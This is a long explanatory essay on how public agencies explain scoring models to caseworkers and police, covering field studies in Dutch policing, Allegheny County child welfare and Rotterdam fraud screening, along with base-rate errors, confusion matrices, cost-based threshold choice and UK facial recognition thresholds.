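In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed philosophical and psychological research on everyday explanation. He found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and are satisfied with one or two causes that account for the difference. A caseworker might ask why the model flagged this bakery and not the one across the street. SHAP, however, normally compares a case with the average case. If each bakery shares its address with another business, that fact could rank first in the SHAP results without explaining why the model flagged only one.

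Later researchers added that the person explaining cannot know in advance what the listener is missing. If a model recommends an unusual set of courses to a job seeker, the job seeker may want to know why, or only how to refuse, and may discover which while talking. The two build the explanation together, with a good explainer watching for confusion and adjusting, and the listener steering by asking questions.

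In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) argues that explanation does not require access to a model's workings. People explain themselves by redescribing what they did in terms that suit the listener, without revealing their thoughts. Esposito considers an explanation successful if the listener understands "enough to respond, object, elaborate". However, Esposito is writing mainly about software that generates explanations, and accepts explanations that differ from the model's actual process, which Rudin objects to. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a colleague's explanation to a program's.

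Hildebrandt (2023), in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, argues that people understand a system better by learning how its developers chose proxies, the records that stand in for things they cannot measure, than by following its calculations. Developers of a fraud model have to choose these proxies and decide which past cases count as fraud, just as someone counting the cups in a building first has to decide whether a small espresso glass is a cup. A model trained on frauds found by inspectors will reflect what those inspectors looked for. A caseworker can understand this quickly if told, but might not discover it even after long study of the model's weights.

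Hildebrandt also suggests that staff should treat outliers in fraud detection as cases to examine more closely, not as suspects. The suggestion draws on work by anthropologists who trained a neural network on 175,000 Facebook comments to predict people's emoji reactions. They used the network's failures to find ambiguous comments that a person needed to interpret.

Software can provide some social explanation too. In 2021 Upol Ehsan and colleagues proposed social transparency, which supplements a model's output with notes on who did what with it, when and why. A caseworker might read that a colleague dismissed a similar flag in March because the address belonged to an accountant. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that the method works even if the model is completely opaque, because the notes describe what people did.

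### How the two kinds compare

| | Technical explanation | Social explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Usually one output, such as why this score is high | The system's purpose, data and limits, and what colleagues did with earlier outputs |
| Who explains | A program | Colleagues, trainers and data scientists |
| What counts as success | The explanation matches how the model behaves | The person can do something with it, such as question a flag or choose what to check |
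| How to check it | Change the inputs and see whether the score moves as described | Test whether the people who received it predict mistakes or decide better |
| How it fails | It is true of the model but misleads people about the case, or they cannot use it | It is plausible, easy to use and wrong |

An agency can use both social explanation and technical methods. A data scientist who gets a question from a caseworker may well run SHAP to answer it, then explain in ordinary words what the result does and doesn't mean.

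### One flagged company, explained twice

The invented company in the SHAP example scored 30%, enough for a flag at a threshold of 20%.

With a technical explanation, the caseworker sees that the shared address added 16 points and the director's earlier bankruptcy added 12, and knows to check both records.

Suppose the caseworker asks around instead. A colleague recognises the address as an accountancy firm's and remembers three earlier flags there, all for honest companies. A data scientist explains that the scores are well calibrated, so about 30 in 100 companies with this score turn out to be frauds. The data scientist adds that a company was labelled a fraud in the training data only if the agency had struck it off the register. The caseworker now knows something about the address that was not in the data, how far to trust the flag, and what "fraud" means in the model's output.

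The colleague's memory is weak evidence against the score, and not enough reason to close the file. If 30% of such companies are frauds, and the cases are independent, three in a row will all be honest about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%). The evidence is weaker still if earlier caseworkers closed those three files only because they also recognised the address. Caseworkers could then repeat the story about the accountant for years, and miss a fraudster who rented a desk there. The SHAP list would at least have reminded the caseworker of the bankruptcy, but with either explanation somebody still has to phone the director.

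### Police staff who replaced the predictions

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, is the best field study of people who explain a model to others. It reports on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police that ended in 2019. One of the three researchers worked alongside intelligence officers at a police station in a large city, and also interviewed data scientists and police managers.

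The police had developed the Crime Anticipation System, a model that predicted where and when burglaries and other common crimes were most likely in the coming week. It divided the country into small squares and used 47 facts about each, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. Thresholds determined whether a square appeared on the map and in what colour. The managers who planned patrols never really looked at the map, so intelligence officers, who had previously searched databases in a back office, interpreted it for them. The data scientists thought that these officers didn't need to know how the model worked.

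At first the officers simply passed the predictions on. To make the weekly list, they had to choose a time slot from a menu 168 times. Managers found the list too long and ignored much of it.

The officers then tried to find out why the model made its predictions. One of them, Fred, explained that if the model had marked an area because of past crimes, police could patrol it, but if it had done so because wealthy people lived there, they should warn residents to improve their locks. The officers asked for a tool that would show the reasons, but got only a list of the model's variables.

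From reading old burglary reports, they did work out for themselves a likely reason why the model often predicted burglaries in the morning. A victim who had been out all day would report that the burglary happened between 08:00 and 18:00, and the model seemed to use only the starting time. They suggested another method to the data scientists, who replied that their own was the "only scientifically proven method".

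Conversation went better with the police managers, who wanted short, concrete advice. The officers cut the weekly predictions from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in places that had had none the week before, and added details about housing or possible suspects. Managers gave the officers a regular slot in their meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award. Managers largely credited the model, although the fall may have had other causes.

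Eventually the officers stopped relying on the predictions. They had a tool built in Excel that showed patterns in past crimes, which they could follow and explain. Their advice to managers shrank to a single slide with no source, and the managers did not notice that it no longer came from the model.

The officers may have been right to replace the model's advice with their own. They had found what looked like a real flaw, and nobody had acted on it. But neither Waardenburg and colleagues nor the police measured whether the officers' advice was more accurate than the model's.

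The study is also weaker evidence about opaque models than its title suggests. The model was a logistic regression, so the data scientists could have listed the facts behind each red square and the weight each one carried. The officers could not understand it partly because the people who built it worked in another building, met them about twice a year and did not act on their questions. At the Danish Business Authority, where caseworkers and data scientists talked regularly, a complaint could lead to a model being retrained.

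### Inspectors who changed a model before it went into use

Arnaboldi and Brusasco's *Searching XAI collaborating with manager* describes a project in which developers did listen. An unnamed public agency that protects workers from physical and economic harm charges employers according to the risks their staff face. Employers declare the tasks and wages themselves, and the agency can inspect only some of them, so it wanted a model to help choose which employers to inspect.

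The developers met managers and officers almost weekly. They spent six months building the first version, assuming that employers who cheat behave similarly in every sector. For each candidate, it found similar companies that inspectors had already visited. When staff tried it on realistic work, they saw that it grouped sectors too broadly and picked out companies that posed no risk. Staff brought in a statistician who knew the industry data to explain the problem to the developers. The second version described the usual patterns of declarations within each sector and ranked companies for a closer look.

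Staff learned as much from the process as they taught the developers. Some early suggestions to the developers proved unsuitable, which people realised only when they had something to test. Arnaboldi and Brusasco found that the discussion shifted from explaining to asking better questions. The privacy expert, however, did not want to discuss the design at all and preferred to check the result from a distance.

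This is good evidence that an exchange can expose a fault that developers missed, but it covers only the design stage. The two researchers, one of whom helped to implement the project, report no error rates for either version, so the second may have seemed more sensible to staff without detecting more false declarations.

*Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm* (Rajiv, 2023), a master's thesis, also finds that different jobs call for different explanations. It draws on interviews with 16 managers, data scientists and specialists at two Dutch national agencies. Many of the agencies' models worked technically but never came into wider use, and some of the obstacles were unrelated to how the models were explained.

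### What an account of the model leaves out

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model shows how many problems can arise outside the model itself. The city used the model, which was built with gradient boosting and had 315 inputs, to choose which benefit recipients to re-examine. It led to 22% of the fraud investigations in 2019. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021, and journalists later found that it performed poorly and disproportionately selected people from vulnerable groups.

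In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) mapped the people and procedures around the model and identified five ways it could have caused harm. They then asked whether technical explanations could have helped, assuming the explanations were as good as possible.

| Possible problem | Would a technical explanation help? |
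|---|---|
| The inputs are biased, subjective or irrelevant | Not enough, because people have to judge whether an input is fair to use |
| Staff cannot interpret or challenge the results | Yes, partly |
| The city does not tell recipients that a model selected them | No |
| Recipients find it hard to complain | Yes, partly, by showing them what they could change |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No |

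Even the two more promising approaches in the table have practical problems. When Buszydlik and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for the model, some required changing as many as 70 inputs, which is useless advice for a benefit recipient. Staff looking for combinations of inputs that disadvantaged particular groups would have had 49,455 pairs to examine, and even pairs would not have been enough to describe a single mother, which took about five inputs. A readable model with 315 inputs would have had much the same problem.

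Colleagues who knew the whole process could have warned staff about all five problems, including those that no explanation of the model would reveal. But knowing that the same person is facing a third investigation does not prevent it. The city also needed a rule against pointless repeat investigations and a letter telling people how it had selected them. The case supports explaining the whole system to staff, but it does not show that any explanation would have been enough.

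The five problems are possibilities that Buszydlik and colleagues worked out from public documents, although some did occur. The city declined an interview, and other analysts might have listed different problems.

### Confidence without accuracy

Esposito concedes that an explanation can succeed as communication without leading anyone to use the results well. Social explanation is very vulnerable to this problem. If a police manager hears that burglars are targeting student houses with old locks, the explanation succeeds by Esposito's measure because the manager can respond, object and elaborate, even if the account has nothing to do with the prediction.

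Anyone with access to a model can check a technical explanation of it by changing an input and watching the score. A colleague's account of why the model gets things wrong has no such built-in check, and it also spreads. If ten caseworkers each misread a model differently, their mistakes may partly cancel out, and they may notice that they disagree. But if a respected colleague has taught them all the same wrong rule, they will all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

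Intermediaries may also have reasons to sound more certain than they are. The Dutch intelligence officers gained a seat at management meetings because they gave short, definite advice. An officer who kept saying that nobody knew why a square had turned red would probably have lost that seat, even though this would often have been true.

Defenders of social explanation can rightly reply that technical explanations have the same weakness, as the Portuguese experiment showed. But this shows only that confidence is a bad measure of both kinds of explanation.

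### Asking staff to predict where the model will fail

An agency could check whether staff understand a model's limits by asking them to predict its mistakes. None of the studies described here did this, but it would not need new technology.

Caseworkers could first list the kinds of case they expect the model to handle badly. Data scientists would then calculate its error rates for those kinds, using cases with confirmed outcomes. For example, they could test the Danish caseworker Daniel's warning about bakeries. Suppose the confirmed frauds include 50 bakeries and 50 flower shops, and the model flagged 40 of the bakeries but only 15 of the flower shops. Its recall is 80% for bakeries and 30% for flower shops, so the warning is correct. If it flagged 38 of the flower shops, its recall for them is 76%, and the warning is out of date. The confirmed cases must include frauds that the model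 did not flag, because those matter most for this test.

A harder version uses individual files. The agency gives a caseworker 40 flagged cases, half of them fraudulent and half honest, and asks which flags were wrong. Someone guessing would get about 20 right and have about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more. Experienced caseworkers might do well just because they know companies, so a high score alone would not show that they understand the model. To find out whether the explanation helped, the agency could randomly assign some staff to sessions with data scientists and others to a written summary only, then compare the groups' scores.

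Intermediaries need a separate test because their changes can hide the model's output from everyone else. The Dutch officers could have recorded the burglary predictions they deleted and later counted the burglaries in those places. Police had not acted on the deleted predictions, so extra patrols would not have distorted the count. If burglaries were clearly more common there than in similar areas the model had not marked, the officers had been deleting useful warnings.

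## Whether staff read scores and stated limits correctly

A caseworker can study a scoring sheet, a SHAP chart or a colleague's account of a model and still misunderstand the number on the screen. Field studies and experiments point to four common mistakes:

- taking a similarity score for the probability that two faces match
- ignoring how rare an outcome is
- mistaking which outcome the model predicts
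- treating a flag as a finding, when it is only a reason to look further.

### How hotline staff in Allegheny County learned about their tool

The most detailed evidence on what staff believe about a score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, its child abuse hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a regression that draws on hundreds of items of administrative data. When someone reports a concern, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later place the child outside the home. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Both can disagree with the score, but a supervisor who wants to close a case that scores 18 or more must go through an override process and explain why.

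*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most knew very little about how their scoring tool worked or what data it used, although many had used it for years. Their training had covered how to run the tool and view the score. One screener asked the interviewer which facts the tool took into account.

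The county had published documentation about the tool online but deliberately told its own staff little, because the designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. As a result, the people who used the tool every day did not understand how it worked, even though it was a regression that an auditor could inspect.

Screeners in Allegheny found their own ways to learn how the tool scored families. They read a family's history, guessed the score and then ran the tool. In their open office, they discussed scores that surprised them. Some ran the tool without one family member, then ran it again with that person included, and compared the scores. Zytek and colleagues built a what-if page for this kind of comparison for screeners in Colorado, and several Allegheny workers wanted a similar feature.

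These methods worked fairly well. Workers often predicted scores accurately, and Kawakami and colleagues found that their beliefs about the inputs were broadly right, with some important exceptions:

| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a report means a higher score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered the score |
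| More contact with public services means a higher score | Partly correct: substance abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong since 2018, when the developers added broad categories of allegation |

One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score. The screener then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse by a caregiver for a family with an earlier report of truancy and reran the tool, and the score went up.

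A wrong belief about the inputs can lead staff to count the same fact twice. A screener who thinks the tool ignores the allegation may see a score of 15, remember that the caller described drug use, and raise their estimate of the risk, even though the score already accounts for drug use, at least roughly. The same adjustment would be sensible in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, where the model leaves out the new report. Both counties use a scale of 1 to 20, so a screener who moved from one to the other could easily make this mistake.

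Correct beliefs also caused problems. One participant knew that the type of allegation affected the score and was reluctant to "go super crazy on allegations" when filling in the form, for fear of raising the score unfairly. The county had hoped to prevent this kind of behaviour by not telling staff what affected the score.

The betting game also teaches screeners only to imitate the tool. A screener who correctly guesses a score of 17 still doesn't know how much that score should worry them. To learn that, they would have to find out how many children with that score the authorities later placed outside the home.

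The county let staff send questions and comments to the people who maintained the tool, but staff rarely got an answer they found useful and did not feel listened to. Some said the replies just explained why the score was right. Over time, staff discussed the tool's behaviour less often among themselves, and some stopped sending comments.

### Mistaking what the score predicts

The Allegheny score predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, but the screener has to decide whether a report needs investigating now. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers knew about this mismatch and adjusted how they used the score. One supervisor said that benefit claims and old crimes stay in the records and raise the score, but don't mean that the child in the report is being mistreated. The model no longer used welfare records, but the supervisor was right that something can raise the score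 without being a sign of mistreatment.

In individual cases the distinction was harder to keep. The same supervisor said it was easy to see when a score "will appear wrong", and gave the example of a teenager who was reported only for truancy but got a high score. Missing school does not put a 15-year-old in immediate danger, so there may be good reason to close the report. But that doesn't make the score wrong, because a teenager with a long history in the county's records might well be living in care two years later. To find out whether the tool overestimates the risk for truants, the county would have to follow up those with high scores and count how many were placed in care.

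The difference affects what a family is offered. The supervisor can ignore a score that is wrong. But if the score is a sound forecast that has little to do with today's report, the family may need help before things get worse, even though nobody needs to investigate this week.

Caseworkers and courts decide on placement, so a forecast of it depends on how they have treated similar families in the past, as well as on what happens at home. A screener who reads the score as the risk of abuse will miss this. Two families with equally dangerous homes could get different scores if the authorities have been quicker to remove children from families like the first than from families like the second.

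Workers were better at noticing when the records behind a score were misleading. Some families had high scores after several reports, which screeners suspected came from parents in a custody dispute reporting each other. In another case, the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff also sent one low-scoring case for investigation because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative who was missing from the tool's data. In each case, the worker knew a specific fact that the model lacked and could say whether it should raise or lower the estimate.

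These findings come from 13 people in one office, and the researchers saw call screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool. Using the published model, the researchers could check whether workers knew which inputs raised or lowered the score, but not whether they had a realistic idea of how much each input counted.

### Treating a flag as a finding

When a case in Allegheny scores 18, the screen shows a message that it must go for investigation. Staff call such cases "high risk protocol". A supervisor described screeners who saw only a minor allegation but asked, "Do I have to?" because of the label. Staff believed that an analytics team was watching how often they overrode the requirement, so some sent families for investigation against their own judgment.

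Staff can know that a score of 19 doesn't show that a child is in danger and still go along with the flag to avoid trouble, so what they do with a flag is weak evidence of what they think it means. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) makes the related criticism that most studies of human–AI decisions are isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites, which leave out the time limits, scarce resources and organisational pressures of a real agency.

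Police investigators face a similar problem with searches of stored photographs. An operator checks the software's possible matches before passing one to the investigating officer. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST.

In November 2026, HMICFRS, which inspects the police in England and Wales, published its findings on these searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. Candelario's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by a company that sells face-comparison software, quotes the inspectors as finding that officers in some cases placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Police also failed to record some uses of the software, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

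The operator's approval may make a match look stronger than it is. The software and the operator have compared the same two pictures, though an officer could reasonably think that each has identified the suspect separately. The software also selects the faces that are hardest to tell from the suspect's, so if the suspect isn't in the database, the operator may be looking at whichever stranger, among millions, most resembles the suspect. A phone record that places the person near the crime would be a more independent check than a second look at the face.

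The inspectors' finding does not show why officers skipped the checks. Some may have believed that a match proves identity, while others may have known it doesn't but lacked time to check. Training would help the first group, and the second would need more time or a rule against making an arrest without other evidence. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also called for better training. In its August 2026 report, described in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, it asked forces to make sure staff understand their roles and responsibilities when using facial recognition. It found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but were inconsistent overall.

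Missing records make it harder to correct either problem. If a force doesn't log which matches it followed up and how they turned out, it can't tell its officers how often a match is right.

### Taking similarity for probability

The National Academies warn against reading a similarity score as the probability of a correct match, as an officer would by taking a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance. None of the field studies described here asked officers what they thought such a score meant, so these studies don't show how common the mistake is.

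The published statistics can be misread in a similar way. According to Candelario, UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them (about 215,600) returned at least one possible match. The 74% includes searches that returned only strangers, so it does not measure how often the software finds the right person.

In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, when the person was not in the database, the software returned a stranger in 2.7% of searches at one setting and 32.6% at a looser one. If we assume for simplicity that the software always finds people who are in the database, the same 74% return rate could mean that about one in 100 of the searches with a result produced only strangers, at the lower error rate, or about one in six, at the higher rate. Neither figure is an estimate of the error rate in police searches, because the test collection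 was far smaller than the real database.

Even an officer who knows a system's correct error rate for the whole population may misjudge the risk of error for a particular person, because rates can differ widely between groups. Candelario cites a Federation of American Scientists figure that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. If the rate for the men were one in 100,000, the rate for the women would be about one in 280.

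### Ignoring how rare the outcome is

In the invented example of 10,000 company registrations, an agency could describe its model at the 0.2 threshold like this: 2% of companies are fraudulent, and the model flags 75% of the fraudulent ones and about 2.6% of the honest ones. Asked how likely a flagged company is to be a fraud, many people would say about 75%. The answer is 37.5%, because there are so many more honest companies to flag by mistake. To get there from the percentages, a caseworker has to calculate:

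(0.02 × 0.75) ÷ (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.0255) = 0.375

Counts make it much easier to see how likely a flagged company is to be fraudulent. If a model flags 150 of the 200 fraudulent companies in a group of 10,000, and also flags 250 of the 9,800 honest ones, then 150 of the 400 flagged companies are fraudulent.

Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors similar problems about medical tests. The doctors reached the right answer 10% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies, which is still less than half.

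An agency can spare its staff the calculation by showing the result on screen, such as "Of every 100 companies flagged at this threshold, about 38 are frauds." Someone then has to update the sentence whenever the threshold or the mix of companies changes, or staff will confidently rely on an outdated figure.

Agencies that publish more detail usually use a table of right and wrong results, which data scientists call a confusion matrix. For the same model and threshold, it looks like this:

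| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,550 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A caseworker with a flagged file should read across the top row, where 150 out of 400 gives a precision of 37.5%. Reading down the first column gives a recall of 75%, or 150 out of 200. The two are easy to confuse because both start from the same cell.

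For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding of Algorithm Performance*, Hong Shen, Haojian Jin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 about confusion matrices, which are tables that count a model's correct and incorrect predictions. Lay readers struggled with terms such as "false positive", with which way to read the table, and with how its numbers related to one another. The researchers then tested several redesigns on 483 people, using a model that predicts reoffending. Readers understood more when the terms were explained using the case itself, for example that the model predicted someone would reoffend but they did not. A flow chart helped most with questions that had a right answer, because it showed readers where to start.

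For the caseworker, such a chart would start with 10,000 companies, split them into 400 flagged and 9,600 not flagged, and then divide each group into fraudulent and honest companies. The participants were members of the public. Reading a chart correctly in a survey is also easier than remembering it while working through a queue of files, but the redesign costs an agency almost nothing.

### The same risk in different words

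Stating a single risk as a frequency instead of a percentage can change a decision without adding any information, so frequencies are not always the safer choice. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that patients like this one had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence after discharge, 21% refused to discharge the patient. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused.

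The two statements mean the same thing. One likely reason for the difference is that "20 out of 100" makes people picture 20 violent patients, while a percentage stays abstract. The experiment can't show which group decided better, because how much risk to accept is a matter of values. But an agency can make its staff much more or much less cautious by rewording a screen. If two offices describe the same risk differently, their clients may get different treatment.

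The counts that helped Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's doctors showed how many people had the disease, how many did not, and how many in each group tested positive. The doctors could therefore see how the rarity of the disease affected the chance that someone who tested positive had it. "20 out of 100" only restates a percentage, without that comparison.

Words such as "high" are even vaguer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability terms fixed meanings, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries read these terms. People tended to read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range as well as the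 words.

Labels in public agencies can also mislead because "high" often means only that a case ranks above others. In Douglas County, even the top score meant only a 35% chance of placement, so a caseworker who took it to mean that a child would probably be placed would be wrong about most of the children with that score.

A number beside the label would help only if staff use it, and the Douglas County teams did not discuss the percentage on their screen. The agency might have done better to make the percentage the main number, or to ask teams to read it aloud before discussing a family.

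### Generative tools that show no score

Language models that write case notes or summarise interviews usually give staff no score and no threshold. The models produce a fluent paragraph in which an invented sentence looks just like an accurate one. Staff also have no setting they can change to get fewer false alarms while accepting more missed cases.

There is less evidence about how staff learn the limits of these tools. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) reports on design workshops with 27 social service practitioners, after which 24 tried a prototype on real case data. They saw uses for it in paperwork, assessment and staff supervision, but the study also identified risks to client safety and risks from the tool's errors and from workers losing their skills. Because this was a trial of a prototype, it can't show what practitioners would still be checking after a year of routine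 use.

Trying the tool on a familiar case is a sensible way to start, because a social worker who was at the interview can spot a statement the client never made. Omissions are harder to catch because the worker has to remember what should be there. A colleague who opens the file six months later can't spot either kind of error, and may mistake a model's fabricated sentence for something the client said. This is similar to treating a flag as a finding, but it can be worse because nothing in the file may show that the sentence needs checking.

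Precision and recall can be adapted to these tools even though the tools have no threshold. Suppose an interview contains 20 facts that matter to the case. The summary makes 16 statements, and the recording supports 15 of them, each of which gives a different one of the 20 facts. Precision is 15 out of 16, or 94%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Someone who checked only whether the statements were true would find the one mistake but not the five missing facts.

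An agency could have staff check a random sample of summaries against the recordings and report the results separately for interviews with an interpreter, several speakers or a young child. Social workers would then know which kinds of summaries to read most carefully. They would still have to check each summary, because even one from an easy interview can leave out the most important sentence.

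## What a change of threshold does, and who should decide it

A scoring model, unlike a tool that writes summaries, has a threshold that someone in the agency can change. Changing it reduces one kind of mistake but increases another, and the two kinds usually hurt different people. Wrongly flagging an honest founder harms that founder, while missing a fraud harms creditors and taxpayers.

### Working out a threshold from the cost of mistakes

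If the score is a calibrated probability, an agency can calculate the best threshold from the harm each mistake does. Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a missed case, and take a company whose probability of being a fraud is p. If the agency flags it, the company is honest with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving it alone is p × C_FN. The agency should flag the company when flagging costs no more than leaving it alone:

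(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If an agency thinks a missed fraud does four times as much harm as a false flag, it gives the two mistakes weights of 4 and 1, and its threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If it thinks they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

In the invented example of 10,000 registrations, the better of the two thresholds depends on these costs:

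| Cost of a missed fraud (a false flag costs 1) | Total cost at threshold 0.6 (25 false flags, 125 missed frauds) | Total cost at threshold 0.2 (250 false flags, 50 missed frauds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 + 125 = 150 | 250 + 50 = 300 |
| 3 | 25 + 375 = 400 | 250 + 150 = 400 |
| 4 | 25 + 500 = 525 | 250 + 200 = 450 |

The two thresholds are equally good if a missed fraud is three times as bad as a false flag. The agency should prefer 0.2 if the ratio is higher and 0.6 if it is lower. Data scientists can supply every other number in the table, but they can't learn from more data about companies how much an honest founder's lost week matters compared with an unpaid supplier.

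The same rule can be used to work out how a given threshold weighs the two kinds of error. A threshold of t makes sense only if a missed case is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false flag. At 0.6 the ratio is two-thirds, so the agency is acting as if troubling an honest company were one and a half times as bad as letting a fraud through. At 0.05, a missed case is treated as 19 times as bad as a false flag. Managers choose such a ratio whenever they choose a threshold, though few would write it into a policy. A data scientist could tell caseworkers the ratio and ask whether they agree with it.

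Correct decisions can have costs too. Opening a file takes staff time even when the company turns out to be a fraud. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives a more general rule that includes these costs. If every review costs 0.5 on the same scale, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.3.

Staff shortages can push the threshold higher still. A team that can open only 100 files cannot handle the 400 flags that a threshold of 0.2 produces, so it may have to use 0.6 and miss 75 more frauds. The agency would be choosing 0.6 because it lacks staff, not because it thinks false flags are worse than missed frauds. If it recorded both the threshold its costs justify and the one its staff can handle, managers could see how many frauds the agency misses because of the shortage.

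None of this arithmetic works directly on similarity scores, because they are not probabilities. Police have to measure how often the software makes each kind of mistake at each setting, then decide which mix they prefer.

### How British police raised a threshold and lowered it again

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the face search in the Police National Database was biased. A review by the National Physical Laboratory had found that the search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Police chiefs reversed the change the following month after forces complained.

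Wilding and Boffey, citing the council's own documents, reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, forces said that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The documents also acknowledged that the change had significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex.

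The Home Office says forces run about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the higher threshold would have reduced searches with a possible match from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. Investigators would have noticed the loss at once, but people whose faces no longer appeared in the results would not have known of the change.

The public and the data protection regulator, the ICO, found out in December 2025, more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

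### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory published results for five thresholds. It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. The person was in the collection in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. The table shows how often the software found the right person in the first group and how often it returned a stranger in the second.

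| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

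Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 finds eight more people in every 1,000 searches for someone who is in the database. It also returns a stranger in 299 more of every 1,000 searches for someone who is not. This is a poor trade-off unless nearly everyone the police look for is in the database or wrong matches do almost no harm.

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 made the bias larger as a ratio but smaller as a difference. At 0.7, searches for Black people returned a stranger about four times as often as searches for white people, and at 0.8 about 140 times as often. Yet the gap between the two rates shrank from 39 percentage points to 5.5, because wrong matches became rarer for everyone. At 0.9 they disappeared. The figure of 140 is shaky, because the rate for white people at 0.8 was 0.04%, which in a test of this size must come from only one or two wrong matches.

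A stricter setting creates its own inequality, because the software misses some groups more often than others. At 0.9, it found 97.9% of the Asian people in the collection, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. A missed match doesn't harm the person the police are looking for, but it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

The laboratory points out that how often a group appears among wrong matches depends on whose pictures police submit as well as on bias in the software, because most strangers the software returns belong to the same group as the person in the search image. When the laboratory adjusted its results to match the mix of people police arrest, the adjustment sometimes had a larger effect than the software's bias. A higher threshold reduces the number of innocent people in the results but doesn't change whom police choose to search for.

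### Whether the lost leads were useful

The laboratory's results suggest that the higher threshold removed few correct matches. The forces' complaint would be serious if it had removed many. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.9 and police pictures were as clear as the laboratory's. Every result would then show the right person, and a return rate of 14% would mean that about 15 in every 100 searches were for someone in the database (15 × 0.919 ≈ 14). At the lower threshold, 56 of the same 100 searches would have returned results, but at most 15 of those could have included the right person, so at least 41 would have returned only strangers.

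The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, but police often search with poorer images from security cameras. A correct match from a poor image may score 0.75, so a threshold of 0.9 would hide it. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. If most search images were poor, the forces could have lost many good leads.

The fall from 56% to 14% fits either explanation. To tell them apart, police could take old searches in which other evidence later confirmed the person's identity, rerun them at both thresholds, and count the correct matches that disappeared. Wilding and Boffey report no such test. It would have been worth doing before restoring a setting that police chiefs knew to be biased.

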